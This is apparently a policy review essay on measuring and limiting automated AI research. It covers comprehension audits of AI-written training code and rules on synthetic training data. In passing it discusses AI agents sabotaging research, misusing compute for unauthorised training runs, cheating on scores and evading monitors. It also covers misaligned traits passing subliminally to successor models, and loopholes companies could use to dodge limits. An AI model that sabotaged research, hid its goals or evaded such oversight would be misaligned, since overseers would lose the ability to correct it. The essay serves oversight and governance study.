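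METR's scepticism about self-reports comes largely from its own 2025 trial, which randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each of a set of real tasks from open-source projects. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR (2025) found that the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The result is now dated, because it covers only the models of early 2025 and one kind of work, but the developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

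Randomised trials are the best way to find out how much AI helps, but they become harder to run as the answer becomes important. In a follow-up study, METR (2026) reported evidence that newer models do speed developers up. By then, however, many developers refused to take part if it meant doing some tasks without AI. The people who gain most from AI have most reason to refuse, so a trial of those who remain would probably underestimate the effect.

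### Tests of what models can do

Unlike the measures above, tests can be run on a new model before anyone has used it for research. The best known are METR's, which estimate a model's time horizon from how long each task would take a skilled person. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

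This measure is difficult to apply to long tasks. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the set contains. Even an exact horizon would not measure how much AI speeds up research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast when AI will automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they say it is unclear what horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers.

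Data from inside companies suggest that benchmark horizons overstate what AI does in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these horizons with OpenAI and Google figures for the length of real internal tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. The benchmark-based horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts scores on the capabilities index into horizons. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is more serious than a constant gap, which would matter little for detecting acceleration because both trends would still speed up at the same time. A limit set at a two-month horizon, as the critique of OpenAI's framework proposed, could therefore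 apply while models still struggled with much shorter pieces of real research.

Time horizons mostly measure how well AI systems carry out tasks, but people have expected humans to keep supplying the judgement in research. Chan and colleagues describe an early test of judgement by Wen and colleagues (2025), in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks and sometimes outperformed human experts. A fuller test could have models design experiments and draw conclusions, with the same coding agent running the experiments for every model so that differences in coding skill did not affect the result.

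Such a test would be relevant to the argument about bottlenecks, because a model that chooses better experiments gets more from the same chips. For example, if the exponents were 0.6 for computing power and 0.4 for labour, making experiments twice as efficient would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, even if no researcher worked faster. The test would probably have to supply the research problem, so it would not measure the choice of problem, which is often the most consequential one in a company. But it would be a better leading indicator than a coding test, since it would measure one of the abilities that a company would need to automate last.

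Epoch AI instead rates what AI does in each task of actual work, on a scale from 0 to 5. This shows where people are still involved, which a single horizon cannot. But the ratings describe autonomy, and a task can move from 2 to 4 without getting any faster if the person who used to write the code now waits for the agent and checks the result. Benjamin Todd has extrapolated such figures from Anthropic's internal data. His projection, quoted by Mowshowitz, has Claude leading most of the company's research by mid-2027 and coming close to full automation by the end of that year. It assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to hand over as the earlier ones.

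### Combining the measures

Because each measure errs in its own way, Chan and colleagues propose tracking 14 of them. They fall into six groups:

| What to track | Metrics | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research ability | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams | Tasks are tidier than real research, and answers leak into training data |
| Risk of sabotage | Whether monitors catch a model told to sabotage research; tests for misalignment | Models may recognise a test and behave differently |
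| Efficiency | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Gains from people and from AI look the same |
| Staff reports | Productivity and AI use; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | People misjudge how much AI helps |
| Records of work | How staff spend their time; defects in AI output; attempts by AI to subvert research | Nobody counts a defect or an attempt that nobody notices |
| Organisation | Headcount and performance of researchers; uses of computing power; computing's share of spending; what AI may do without approval | Chip prices, hiring plans and growth in customers also change these |

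Only the efficiency metric measures the pace of progress directly. If reaching a given score takes half as much computing power as it did a year ago, efficiency has doubled in a year, and a company could compare that rate with its earlier one. Several of the other metrics concern oversight, including whether people catch AI's mistakes, and a company could do badly on those even if its progress had not sped up.

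The metrics are more informative together. Chan and colleagues would worry if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also rose. Similarly, a rise in self-reported productivity is weak evidence of faster research on its own, but it would be more convincing if efficiency also improved faster than before and staff were spending their time differently. Spending data also needs support from other metrics. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions the steep rise in OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding, which could reflect faster research or just more use of agents for low-value work.

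Chan and colleagues think companies could record some of the organisational metrics, including how they use their computing power, with relatively little effort. They suggest that companies report these commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry totals. A duty to report might be necessary, because under a voluntary arrangement Anthropic was free to withdraw one such figure, the division of its computing power between capabilities and safety, from METR's assessment.

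## AI-written training code and audits of human understanding

The share of code written by AI is one of the few figures on AI R&D automation that companies already publish, so a government could easily turn it into a limit. It could, for instance, let AI write no more than 80% of the code used to train a successor. But AI-written code is most worrying when none of the people responsible for it know what it does, and a percentage is a poor measure of that. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed allowing AI to contribute only what those people can explain.

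### Why a percentage is a poor limit

The percentage of code written by AI depends heavily on what counts as code. In autumn 2025, Amodei said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the code within Anthropic. According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the share was more like 50% for code that engineers had merged into the company's codebase, and probably closer to 90% if scripts that someone runs once also counted. Anthropic's later figure of over 80% covers only merged lines that the company can trace to Claude. The tracing has gaps, and some of the lines not traced to Claude came from other automatic tools. A company close to a cap on AI-written code could therefore get below it by changing the definition.

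Lines also differ in importance. One line can set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, while thousands of others only draw charts. Suppose people on a team write 1,000 lines and AI writes 4,000, including 2,000 lines of tests for the rest of the code. AI's share is 80%. If the team deletes the tests, the share falls to 67%, and the code is more likely to contain errors.

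Much code has no single author, since an engineer may ask AI for a function, rewrite half of it and have AI fix the result. Chan and colleagues note that companies may have to build systems to track which parts AI wrote. AI tools often leave a mark in the record of a change, but some leave none by default, and a common way of tidying a project's history erases these marks. An engineer could also paste in AI's code and submit it as their own.

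### What human reviewers still check

Even if AI wrote only a small percentage of the code, people might not have read that part. Software companies rely on code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change, called a pull request, before approving it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. Each reviewer had twice as many to handle as before, and automated review covered more of them than human review did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

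The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. This is reassuring for ordinary software, where a fault often causes a crash or a complaint. But a fault in training code may only make the next model slightly different, and people may never trace the difference back to the code.

Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% of 239 surveyed reviewers had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large software company. Of the 322 who answered the relevant question, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. This shift can be sensible if AI catches the small errors, but developers also described shallow or skipped reviews, and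 code authors who took little responsibility for what they submitted.

The evidence closest to AI research comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. Their data include between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The last two rows of this table are calculated from their monthly totals.

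| | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines reviewed | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, mostly because pull requests got bigger. Pull requests grew by 65% when the study detected no AI use and doubled in length when it did, while reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each one. The detection misses a lot of AI use, so the pull requests with no detected AI use probably include AI-written code too. Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention, because people can read carefully without commenting, and an AI reviewer may already have made their points.

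Human review fell most for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Among projects active throughout the study, the June 2026 figure was 44%, so part of the fall came from a change in which projects the study covered.

### Whether people understand work they delegate

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people who direct an AI system can understand the result without reading every line. In the study, 52 developers completed two short tasks using an unfamiliar programming library. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI chat assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17% lower and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because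 the developers working without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Two who had it write code and then asked questions until they understood the answer averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may simply have been more curious.

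*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with the opposite overall result. Among 211 people, access to an assistant raised later scores on a test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among those who had asked for explanations. In other trials, of 1,222 people in total, AI help harmed later performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions. So AI use need not reduce understanding, but delegation often does, and AI companies increasingly delegate whole tasks to agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than their chat assistant, because people using agents don't have to think through a series of questions.

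### The minimum safeguards proposed in 2025

A workshop of 20 experts tried to define what meaningful human approval of AI research would require. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, set out its four recommendations for developers:

- Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models and make sure they are safe.
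- Be able to detect AI agents misusing the company's computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
- Quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
- Protect critical AI software from theft by outsiders, staff and AI systems.

Developers should have the first two safeguards by the time AI agents automate most of their research and engineering. A company reaches this point when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. This threshold is fairly low, because a company crosses it once AI more than doubles what each person gets done. Anthropic has probably reached it, since its staff reported a fourfold gain in March 2026 and Kwa's more cautious central estimate was 2.5-fold.

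The deadline for the other two safeguards may come later, when AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using little computing power and with help from only a handful of people.

Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a company that reached one without the safeguards would not have to stop anything. They also want developers to "fully understand" how their models come about, but do not specify a test. Comprehension audits would add a test and a consequence. The audits would be broader, because auditors could choose any research, safety-critical or not, but they would examine only a sample. They would also do little for the other three safeguards. For example, questioning staff would not reveal an agent secretly using the company's chips.

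### How a comprehension audit works

Auditors examine one "contribution" at a time, meaning a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to the training recipe. A contribution may include hundreds of small code changes across many pull requests, or hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

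In an invented example, three researchers want to make training cheaper. Over three weeks, their agents run 400 small experiments and write 9,000 lines of code. The new training recipe achieves the same test scores with 6% less computing power, and the team adopts it for the next model.

The auditors already know the company's systems and follow its code, experiments and use of computing power. They have a budget for a fixed number of audits. They pick some contributions at random and others because they are important or because the records suggest that nobody looked at them closely. The recipe is one of the contributions picked at random.

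The auditors prepare without telling the team. They read the code, the results and the records of decisions, and may use AI to learn, but they have to understand the work well enough to question people about it themselves. If they find good evidence that people were closely involved, they can drop the audit and explain why in a short report, unless they chose the contribution at random. In the recipe's code, they notice that an agent added a rule to skip any batch of training data that makes the model's error jump.

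The company then gets short notice of a meeting that might last up to ninety minutes. The researchers may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must also disclose anything they learned only after adopting the recipe. Between them, they need a deep understanding of the design, the code and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the findings. They don't have to explain the trained model's behaviour beyond what the field already knows.

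In the example, the team explains clearly why it changed the learning rate and how it compared the old and new recipes. An auditor asks what the program does when the error jumps, and a researcher answers that it lowers the learning rate. When the auditor asks to see where the code does this, the researcher finds a rule that skips the batch instead. Nobody on the team knows how much data the recipe skips, or what kind.

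The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline and is for gaps in less critical areas or gaps created when a colleague left. A single critical gap is enough to fail the recipe, despite the good answers about its design. The 6% saving might come from skipping the hardest examples, and the skipped data might include much of the material meant to make the model safe.

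The team could have passed if it had known about the rule and wrongly judged it harmless. In a fictional case that Bodkin and colleagues use to test their grading, an engineer gets an odd test result, runs the test again, and reports only the second run. The engineer passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because they noticed the problem, can list plausible causes and can explain their decision not to investigate further. They pass even though they never found the cause and cannot justify leaving out the first run. The audits penalise ignorance of the work, not poor scientific judgement, partly so that people have less reason to hide mistakes.

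The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to an audit review board, which could be a regulator, an accrediting body or an oversight team inside the company. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a new one.

### What a failure stops

After the failure, the team must stop developing the recipe, but other work continues. The company may not release any system that depends on the recipe, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed the fix. The researchers would have to find out what the recipe skips, decide whether to keep the rule, and show that they understand it. The restrictions remain during an appeal and also apply if the meeting does not take place in time, so the team gains nothing by stalling.

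If the company has already trained its next model with the recipe, a failed audit blocks that model, and fixing the problem may mean repeating the training. The auditors would then be under great pressure to pass the team. Auditing a recipe before the large training run would be better. The auditors follow approvals for such runs, but the proposal does not require every recipe to pass an audit first.

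After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. If the problem is company-wide, the company must also change its research process and safety framework. Bodkin and colleagues let each company define in that framework when failures trigger these consequences. This is a weakness because a company could set the required number of failures so high that it never has to suspend a unit.

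### How many audits are enough

Suppose that a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail an audit. One chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, it takes 17 audits to have at least a 99% chance of finding a failure (1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.992). If only 5% would fail, it takes 90.

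| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

Finding one failure does not show how common failures are. Even if only 5% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would find at least one failure 58% of the time. If all 17 passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Random audits are good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, which is their main purpose. They could easily miss the one badly understood change that matters most, so auditors also need to choose suspicious work to audit.

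### Cost, rehearsed answers and independence

The method has no track record at a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits with two full-time auditors. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time, plus time to introduce the auditors to the company. At that rate, 90 audits a quarter would need about eight auditors. A large AI company could easily afford this, although few outsiders have the necessary expertise. The larger burden is the time staff would have to spend understanding their work well enough to pass, which is what would make the audits a limit.

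People might cheat by using AI. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Engineers with a release at stake would have a stronger motive to cheat, so someone would need to watch them closely during the meeting.

Last-minute study is harder to detect, though follow-up questions help, as they did with the recipe. A team that studies hard enough may understand the audited work by the time of the meeting, and the auditors would then wrongly infer that staff understand the unaudited work equally well. If half of the teams that should fail passed this way, the failure rate that auditors could detect would drop from 25% to 12.5%, so they would need 35 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding a failure.

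Auditors who rely on the company for income or access also have a reason to be lenient. Making audits mandatory and not letting the company choose its auditor would reduce this problem. But there are only a few frontier companies, so an auditor that offended one could still lose much of its future business. The pilot would test whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time, not whether they are independent of the company. Agreement matters because a company could otherwise dismiss any failure as one person's opinion.

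### Whether understanding limits speed or risk

The audits slow research only to the extent that human understanding is a bottleneck. If understanding the work took a fifth of researchers' time before AI, and AI cannot shorten this part, then by Amdahl's law research could still run up to five times faster. This limit could also rise, because AI can explain things to people and because a contribution has no maximum size. A company could also double its pace with work that is easy to explain. In Anthropic's illustrative figures, that would take about 330 improvements of 1% in a year, all of which staff might understand.

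Audits of human understanding are more closely connected to risk than to the pace of development. People who know how their training code works are more likely to notice a fault, sabotage, or an agent that has found a way to cheat on a score. The prospect of an audit might also lead them to ask AI for explanations and not just solutions. But a team can understand a training recipe perfectly and still use it to build a dangerous model. The audits also don't require staff to explain the causes of a model's behaviour, since nobody fully can, and misaligned goals would be hardest to find there. A developer worried about both speed and understanding would need a separate limit on pace.

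### Whether AI could do the reviewing

Some companies regard human review as the problem. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before engineers can merge them. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had all passed Anthropic's existing checks, so AI can evidently find errors that people miss. The test does not show whether AI or people miss more errors overall, because it left out the bugs that people had caught.

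AI review does not seem to solve the problem of volume by itself. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used it had no less difficulty keeping up than those who did not. This is only a correlation, and people with the most to review may be the most likely to use AI review, which would hide some of the benefit.

An AI reviewer could easily have told the three researchers that their recipe skips data. But it might have approved the rule as a sensible way to keep training stable, particularly if the reviewer was a copy of the model that wrote the rule. Clymer and colleagues say developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Bodkin and colleagues would keep requiring human oversight until a strong safety case supports removing the requirement. If AI reviewers became reliable enough for such a case, audits of human understanding might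 slow research without making it much safer.

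## Limits on synthetic training data

A team that understands all of its training code may still not know what the new model will learn, because that depends largely on the data. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has written, selected or graded. Limiting its use would restrict what older models can pass on to newer ones, regardless of who writes the code. But an older model can influence the data without leaving any visible trace in it.

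### How models shape their successors' data

A model can contribute to a successor's training data in five ways:

- It can write new examples, such as textbook passages, worked solutions or computer programs.
- It can rewrite human text more clearly, or filter it by scoring each page and discarding the worst.
- It can grade the successor's answers during reinforcement learning, so that the successor learns to give answers that score well.
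- It can build practice tasks, including the programs that check the answers.
- It can act as a teacher whose responses the successor learns to imitate, which researchers call distillation.

Developers that let anyone download their models have published the most about scale. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models describes training data of about 36 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Earlier Qwen models wrote trillions of these, and an automated system labelled more than 30 trillion for qualities such as educational value. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model R1, to teach smaller models to reason. It generated more than 1,800 practice environments for a later model, V3.2. Figures for grading are harder to find.

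The leading American companies say they use synthetic data but not how much. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, lists it among the sources. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* does the same for Anthropic. Companies are most secretive about their training data and computing power, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of AI developers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is more specific, naming GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, which includes text, images, audio and video. It puts the total amount of text above 10 trillion tokens but gives no figure for the synthetic part.

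### Why synthetic data does not limit itself

For a while, rules limiting synthetic training data seemed unnecessary because models trained on AI output would get worse. Shumailov and colleagues showed this decline, which they called model collapse, with a small language model in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each generation on text written by the one before. Rare facts and phrasings disappeared first, and after several generations the output was close to nonsense.

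The decline that Shumailov and colleagues found depended on replacing the human text. It was much milder when they kept 10% of that text in every generation. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse if developers added synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing it. Companies do this, and they also discard bad examples. The AI Index Report 2026, as summarised in Data Stewards' *AI Summer Data Winter*, found that mixing real and synthetic data can speed up training but does not outperform training on high-quality real data. Companies therefore have reason to keep human text but no strong technical reason to stop using synthetic data.

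### What a limit could measure

| Quantity | Records needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | The origin and size of every dataset | Small datasets can have large effects |
| Identity and age of the generating model | Model version, when it finished training, when it produced the data, and any later rewriting | Text from the web arrives without these records |
| Performance lost when the data are removed | Results of a second training run without them | Datasets that teach the same thing hide each other's effect |

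A cap on synthetic data's share of training tokens would be the easiest limit to state, but it could miss small datasets that have large effects. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, they totaled only 4 billion tokens. Some of the models that learned from them had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens, so the examples added roughly 0.02%, yet they made those models much better at mathematics. Grading would be even harder to limit with a token cap, because a score in reinforcement learning adds no text.

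A company could measure the effect of synthetic data directly by removing it and training the model again. Doing this at full scale could double the cost of training, and a smaller test might give misleading results. The result also depends on how the company divides its data. Suppose two synthetic datasets teach the same algebra, so that removing either one leaves the model's algebra score unchanged but removing both lowers it by ten points. A company could split one dataset in half and truthfully report that removing either half had no effect.

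The age of the model generating the data matters most if the worry is that each new model will quickly help to build the next. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and that the waiting time start from the filing. An auditor could then date the model without having a copy of it. The developer would also have to record which model produced each dataset. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a log of all computing work that would include the datasets used in research and whether a model's output feeds into training.

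Taken literally, however, an age limit would forbid most reinforcement learning, because a model trained this way learns from its own attempts, so the model producing the data is always new. In annawang's proposal, continuing to train a model's own weights does not count as using the model. A limit on synthetic data would need a similar exception, but a company could then keep improving a new model on that model's own output for months, as long as it did not start training another.

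### The records Europe already requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format. A company must name the released models that generated its synthetic data and provide information about any unreleased ones. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

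These summaries are a first step toward provenance records, which trace where data came from, but they lack the detail needed to enforce a limit. The Commission does not require companies to report the exact mix of sources. For text, a company only has to say whether it used less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. In the section on synthetic data, companies do not have to state when the generating models finished training or when they produced the data. OpenAI's summary shows that GPT-5.6 helped to train GPT-6 Astra, but an outsider cannot use it to calculate how old GPT-5.6 was at the time. OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models" that it does not name.

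Compliance has been patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August, and AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) mostly graded the available summaries C for transparency and found unclear language about synthetic data. Part of the problem is that the Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. They need to know whose work went into a model, while a regulator trying to slow self-improvement would need to know which models generated its training data, when, and how much.

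### A 90-day rule applied to three items

Suppose a rule bars training data from any model less than 90 days old. A company finishes a model on 1 March and wants to start training its successor on 15 April, when the first model is 45 days old. By then the first model has filtered a collection of web pages, written a mathematical proof, and scored another model's answer.

People wrote all the text in the web pages that the new model filtered. The European Commission does not count the use of AI to clean or enrich data as synthetic data, so a rule that borrowed its definition would probably allow the filtered pages. But a filter that discarded most pages about AI systems deceiving people would change what the successor knew without adding any text. If the rule is meant to limit the new model's influence, it should treat the model's decisions about what to keep as output and bar the filtered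 collection. The company could still use the original pages, or have an older model filter them.

A developer barred from using a new model to filter training data could try to get around the limit by having the model label a small sample of pages. It would then train a simple classifier to copy the model's judgement and filter the rest. A rule that covered only frontier models would not cover the classifier, so the rule would have to treat the classifier's choices as the new model's work.

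The proof is easier to classify because the new model wrote it, so the rule bars training on it even if a proof checker has confirmed every step. Asking an older model to reword the proof should not exempt it either, because Dean and Larsen count output as feeding into training even if a company paraphrases it first.

A mathematician might also post the proof online, where the company's web crawler could collect it. Data Stewards notes that more than half of new online content may now be AI-generated, and OpenAI collected web pages for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026. Without an exemption for public web pages, a company could hardly use recent ones, because it could not tell which models had written them. But a company could exploit the exemption by publishing its own model's output and then collecting it, so the exemption would have to exclude anything that the company or its suppliers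 had put online.

The score is also barred. The Commission counts AI feedback in reinforcement learning as synthetic data, and rightly, because thousands of scores can push a successor towards whatever the grader rates highly. The case would be harder if the new model had written a scoring program, because no model would do the grading but the new model would still have determined what counted as a good answer. Records would therefore have to cover whoever built the task as well as any models used as graders.

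The wording must also specify when the model has to be 90 days old. If it must be 90 days old when it produces the data, nothing it made in March or April becomes usable. If it only has to be that old when the successor trains on the data, the company can produce the data in March, store them, and use them from 30 May. The second version is considerably weaker because the company can do most of the work during the wait.

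Anthropic's 14-day rule, as Häggström reproduces it, covers only research, which might not include routine data production. The waiting period that Amodei recommends for legislation would clearly cover the production of training data, because it would prohibit using a new model to "enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

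### Traits that inspection can miss

A regulator who examines synthetic data but ignores their source could miss traits that a model will learn from them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then trained a student model, GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of those that remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

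A harmful trait spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that training on insecure code had made broadly misaligned. They also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's data. The student gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, while students of normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model, or from models with nearly identical starting weights. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs also makes the student more like the teacher in other ways. The numbers carry the trait only to a student whose weights are arranged like the teacher's, and have no hidden meaning that any reader could decode.

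Other researchers have since tested how general this is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the original effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in a Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues then reproduced it in one of Google's Gemma models, but found that it was fragile and that rewording the prompts often suppressed it. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, an inexpensive training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, subliminal learning may matter much less when a company trains all of a frontier model's weights. This is unsettled for OpenAI's models because the company does not disclose how its training service works. Cloud and colleagues had also produced a version of the effect without LoRA in a small image classifier.

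Inspection can still find false statements, dangerous instructions and openly bad behaviour. But someone who read all 10,000 lists of numbers would have approved them, including those from the misaligned teacher. *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data* (Thakur and Hausenloy, 2025) lists "value drift" among the main governance problems that synthetic data creates. Subliminal learning is one way a model's values could drift unnoticed, even if people checked the data carefully.

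It would therefore help to record whether the generating model and the successor share a base, and the European form already has a field for this. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) says the same of GPT-5.5. If the two models started from different weights, GPT-5.5 probably could not pass traits to GPT-6 Astra subliminally, though it could still pass them on through the explicit content of its examples. The risk is greater within a family of models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) says that each later model in the Gemini 3 Pro family is based on Gemini 3 Pro, so data from one member could affect another in ways that a content filter would miss.

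### Stockpiles, suppliers and customers' logs

A company could keep perfect records of its own data production and still avoid a limit. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, identifies three ways to do so. It presents them as weaknesses in limits on computing power, but they would also weaken a limit on synthetic data.

A company could stockpile synthetic data before the rule takes effect. If it needed 4 trillion synthetic tokens for each new model and could generate 2 trillion a month, six months' notice would let it store enough for three models. If it trained a new model every three months, the rule would not restrict its supply of synthetic text for most of a year.

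Stockpiled synthetic data loses value as the models that wrote it fall further behind newer ones. Companies also cannot grade a future model's answers in advance. Practice tasks should keep their value longer, because each new model can attempt them afresh. The rule could cover stockpiles by barring data from any model that was too new when it produced the data, even if the rule was not yet in force. But this works only if companies already have records of which model produced the data and when, so a duty to keep those records should begin well before the limit does.

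A company could also have an outside firm generate the data, or run and grade the practice attempts, and send back the results. The AI Futures Project proposes that AI companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. This would be a substantial change, since OpenAI used private datasets from third parties for GPT-6 Astra, and its suppliers also created data for particular tasks. A supplier might not know how much of its staff's work came from AI, so a company could break the ban by accident. The ban would also have to cover data that a partner gave away or swapped. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that auditors would have to check whether a company was using its competitors' released models for its own research.

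The third route is through customers. When people use a new model, the company's logs record its answers, along with the users' corrections and complaints. A successor trained on these logs learns from the new model's work, even though nobody at the company asked that model to produce training data. OpenAI says it may use interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex to train its models, including GPT-6 Astra. It reports this as user data, so a limit based only on the synthetic data section of the European form would not cover it. In an illustrative breakdown, Dean and Larsen assign 19% of a company's computing power to ordinary customer use and a further 2% to customer use that feeds back into training.

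The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to train on customer data or on anything else they retain from serving customers. This is stricter than an age limit because it applies to old models as well as new ones. It is also simpler to check because auditors would not have to work out which model wrote each reply. However, companies would lose some of their best evidence of how models fail in real use. The group thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient to enforce its limits if penalties were harsh enough, though it would prefer auditors inside the companies. Neither of the two bans deals with stockpiles.

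### The cost to safety training

Companies also use synthetic data to teach models to behave well. Since 2022, Anthropic has trained models partly by having AI judge their answers against written principles. OpenAI says the synthetic examples it used for GPT-6 Astra had several purposes, including safety. People could write and grade these examples instead, but they would produce far fewer, and some would have to spend their days reading disturbing material. A limit that reduced this training as much as training in coding or mathematics might delay successor models but also make them less safe.

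Under a 90-day rule, companies could still use every older model as a grader, so they would not have to go back to human graders. Their best permitted grader would be about three months behind their newest model. That gap could matter when progress is fast, because a capable successor might learn to give answers that merely look safe to a weaker grader. It would matter more under the AI Futures Project's version, which would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to assist with AI research.

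People have had the least time to study the newest model. If it has goals that nobody has noticed, asking it to write or grade its successor's safety training gives it a direct way to pass them on. The AI Futures Project regards delaying this use of a new model as an advantage of its nine-month rule. Subliminal learning strengthens the argument for delay, since the safety examples could pass on those goals even if people read them and found nothing wrong.

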